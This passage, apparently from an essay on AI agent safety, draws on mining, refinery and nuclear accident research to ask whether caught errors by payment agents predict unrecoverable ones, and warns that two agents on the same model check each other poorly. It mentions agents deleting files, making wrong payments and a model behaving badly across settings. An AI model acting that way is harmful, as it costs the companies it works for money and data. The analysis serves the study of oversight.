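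Yorio and Moore used mines' accidents in one year to predict deaths in the next. The effect disappeared in monthly data, because most mines had no accidents or deaths in a given month. A mine changes little in a year, but a company may replace its agent's model several times in that period. Linking accidents in software to permanent losses elsewhere could therefore take longer than any one model stays in use. A precursor score avoids some of this difficulty because it concerns the remaining safeguards, which a company may keep for years while replacing its models.

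Thousands of companies can run agents on the same model, so a fault that one of them discovers is probably present at the others. One well-investigated accident can therefore be a more useful warning for agents than for coal mines, where a weak roof in one mine has no physical connection to the roof of the next. A company that uses the model for payments could learn of the fault before it does any harm there. However, the conditions may differ, and the experiments on whether a model that behaves badly in one setting also does so in another gave mixed results.

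Shared models also make safeguards less independent. Suppose a company has one agent prepare payments and a second agent check them, and each misses one wrong account number in ten. If they run on the same model, they may miss the same ones, and then 10% of the wrong numbers would get through instead of 1%. As with the two backups, the company would have to test the pair together to find out. A human checker, or a fixed rule that compares the account number with a list of approved suppliers, is less likely to repeat the first agent's mistake.

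The mining study compared accidents and deaths at the same mine, the Texas City warnings came from the same system that later failed, and the nuclear programme scores each event with a model of the plant where it happened. None of this work tested whether accidents in one industry predict disasters in another. It therefore supports using wrong payments that someone caught in time to predict wrong payments that nobody can recover. Using deleted files to predict wrong payments is a bigger step. The evidence from other industries includes a rule about shared causes that applies to this step, but no example of such a forecast working.
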